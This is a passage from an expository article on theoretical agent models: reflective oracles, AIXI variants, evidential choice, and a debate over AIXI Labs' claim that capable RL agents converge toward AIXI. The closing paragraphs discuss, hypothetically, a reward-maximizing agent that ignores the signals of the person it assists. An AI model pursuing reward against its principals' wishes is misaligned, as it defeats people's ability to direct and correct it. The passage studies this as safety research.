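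The definition is circular because the oracle's answers affect what the programs print, the programs determine $\rho$, and $\rho$ determines the right answers. Random answers again prevent a contradiction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every universal prior whose weights an algorithm can approach from below. They do not know whether a given prior has only one such oracle.

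The existence proof requires each program to compute a limit on its number of oracle queries before printing each bit, without consulting the oracle, and then to keep to that limit. A bounded number of queries is enough to find a forecast to any fixed accuracy, but exact planning may require infinitely many, so an agent in this class can only approximate it. For example, in cycle $t$ it could plan $t$ steps ahead to within $1/t$. Agents whose planning improves without limit in this way converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium without needing the off-policy condition.

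A reflective oracle allows exact planning over an infinite future, and agents with different priors can share it. However, it arbitrarily assigns the probability of programs that never finish to the outputs 0 or 1, which affects the mixture. The inductor leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff induction does, but all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior.

Several of the results don't need an oracle:

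| Result | Oracle needed? |
|---|---|
| Two copies learn to cooperate if $\alpha$ is large enough | No |
| Agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium | No, but the theorem assumes the grain of truth |
| A class with all computable universes also contains its own embedded agents | Yes, either kind |
| Such an agent plans exactly over an infinite future | Yes, a reflective oracle |
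| A prior based on program length links policies to environments | No |
| Planning a fixed number of steps ahead can fail forever | No |

### Evidential choice with reflective oracles

In 2025 Wyeth independently proposed the same combination of a reflective oracle, a mixture over actions and percepts, and evidential choice. As with reflective AIXI, the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain it, which removes the main weakness of joint AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues note that one definition of Self-AIXI's action values also makes it an evidential decision theorist that looks one step ahead, while another makes it a causal one.

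An agent that chooses evidentially in this way is still not updateless. Before it compares actions, it conditions on everything it has seen, so it fails Garrabrant's problem involving a coin and a powerful predictor.

Wyeth describes the inductor oracle as roughly halfway between his own approach and logical induction. The programs in the mixture can consult the predictor's forecasts, just as traders in logical induction can see the market's prices. But a logical inductor is computable, and its prices are estimates about calculations that are still running. The reflective universal inductor averages over what every program eventually prints, so the theory still assumes logical omniscience.

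### Does agent design need a theory of logical uncertainty?

Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2015 that work on logical uncertainty was relevant to AI safety, because most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. Outside reviewers questioned the relevance of such work in 2016, and in November 2025 Wyeth doubted that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful for AI safety.

AIXI Labs, a safety organization that Wyeth helped start in 2026, uses AIXI as its model of a very capable AI. Its founders believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They plan to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and then test them on agents built from language models.

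They give several reasons for starting with an ideal that nobody can run. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so they exclude the catastrophes that matter most for safety. A theory that covers only provably efficient algorithms would exclude today's AI systems, which learn shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. Wyeth provisionally regards AIXI as the simplest model that includes the main problems of aligning a superintelligence.

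If that is right, researchers can study many safety problems without first solving logical uncertainty, because a trained system learns its own ways of guessing the results of unfinished calculations. But they would still need a standard for judging whether those guesses are reliable. AIXI Labs acknowledges that its claim about convergence needs to be more rigorous. Its open questions include how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

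A commenter on the announcement accepts that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that real AI systems will do so. AIXI maximizes reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal for the behaviour they want and change their methods when the signal stops working. According to the commenter, this is why developers first train models on large amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning on short, separate tasks, where rewards are easier to judge and the channel that delivers them is relatively secure. The commenter thinks that the problem is better described as an assistance game, in which the learner doesn't know what a person wants and has to infer it from the person's signals.

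The lab replies that language models are the best known approximation to AIXI and says it is developing a theory to understand them. This does not answer the commenter's point about training, because a system can predict as AIXI does without pursuing reward as AIXI does. The commenter suggests a more direct test, presenting a series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one starts to ignore the person's signals, as AIXI would.
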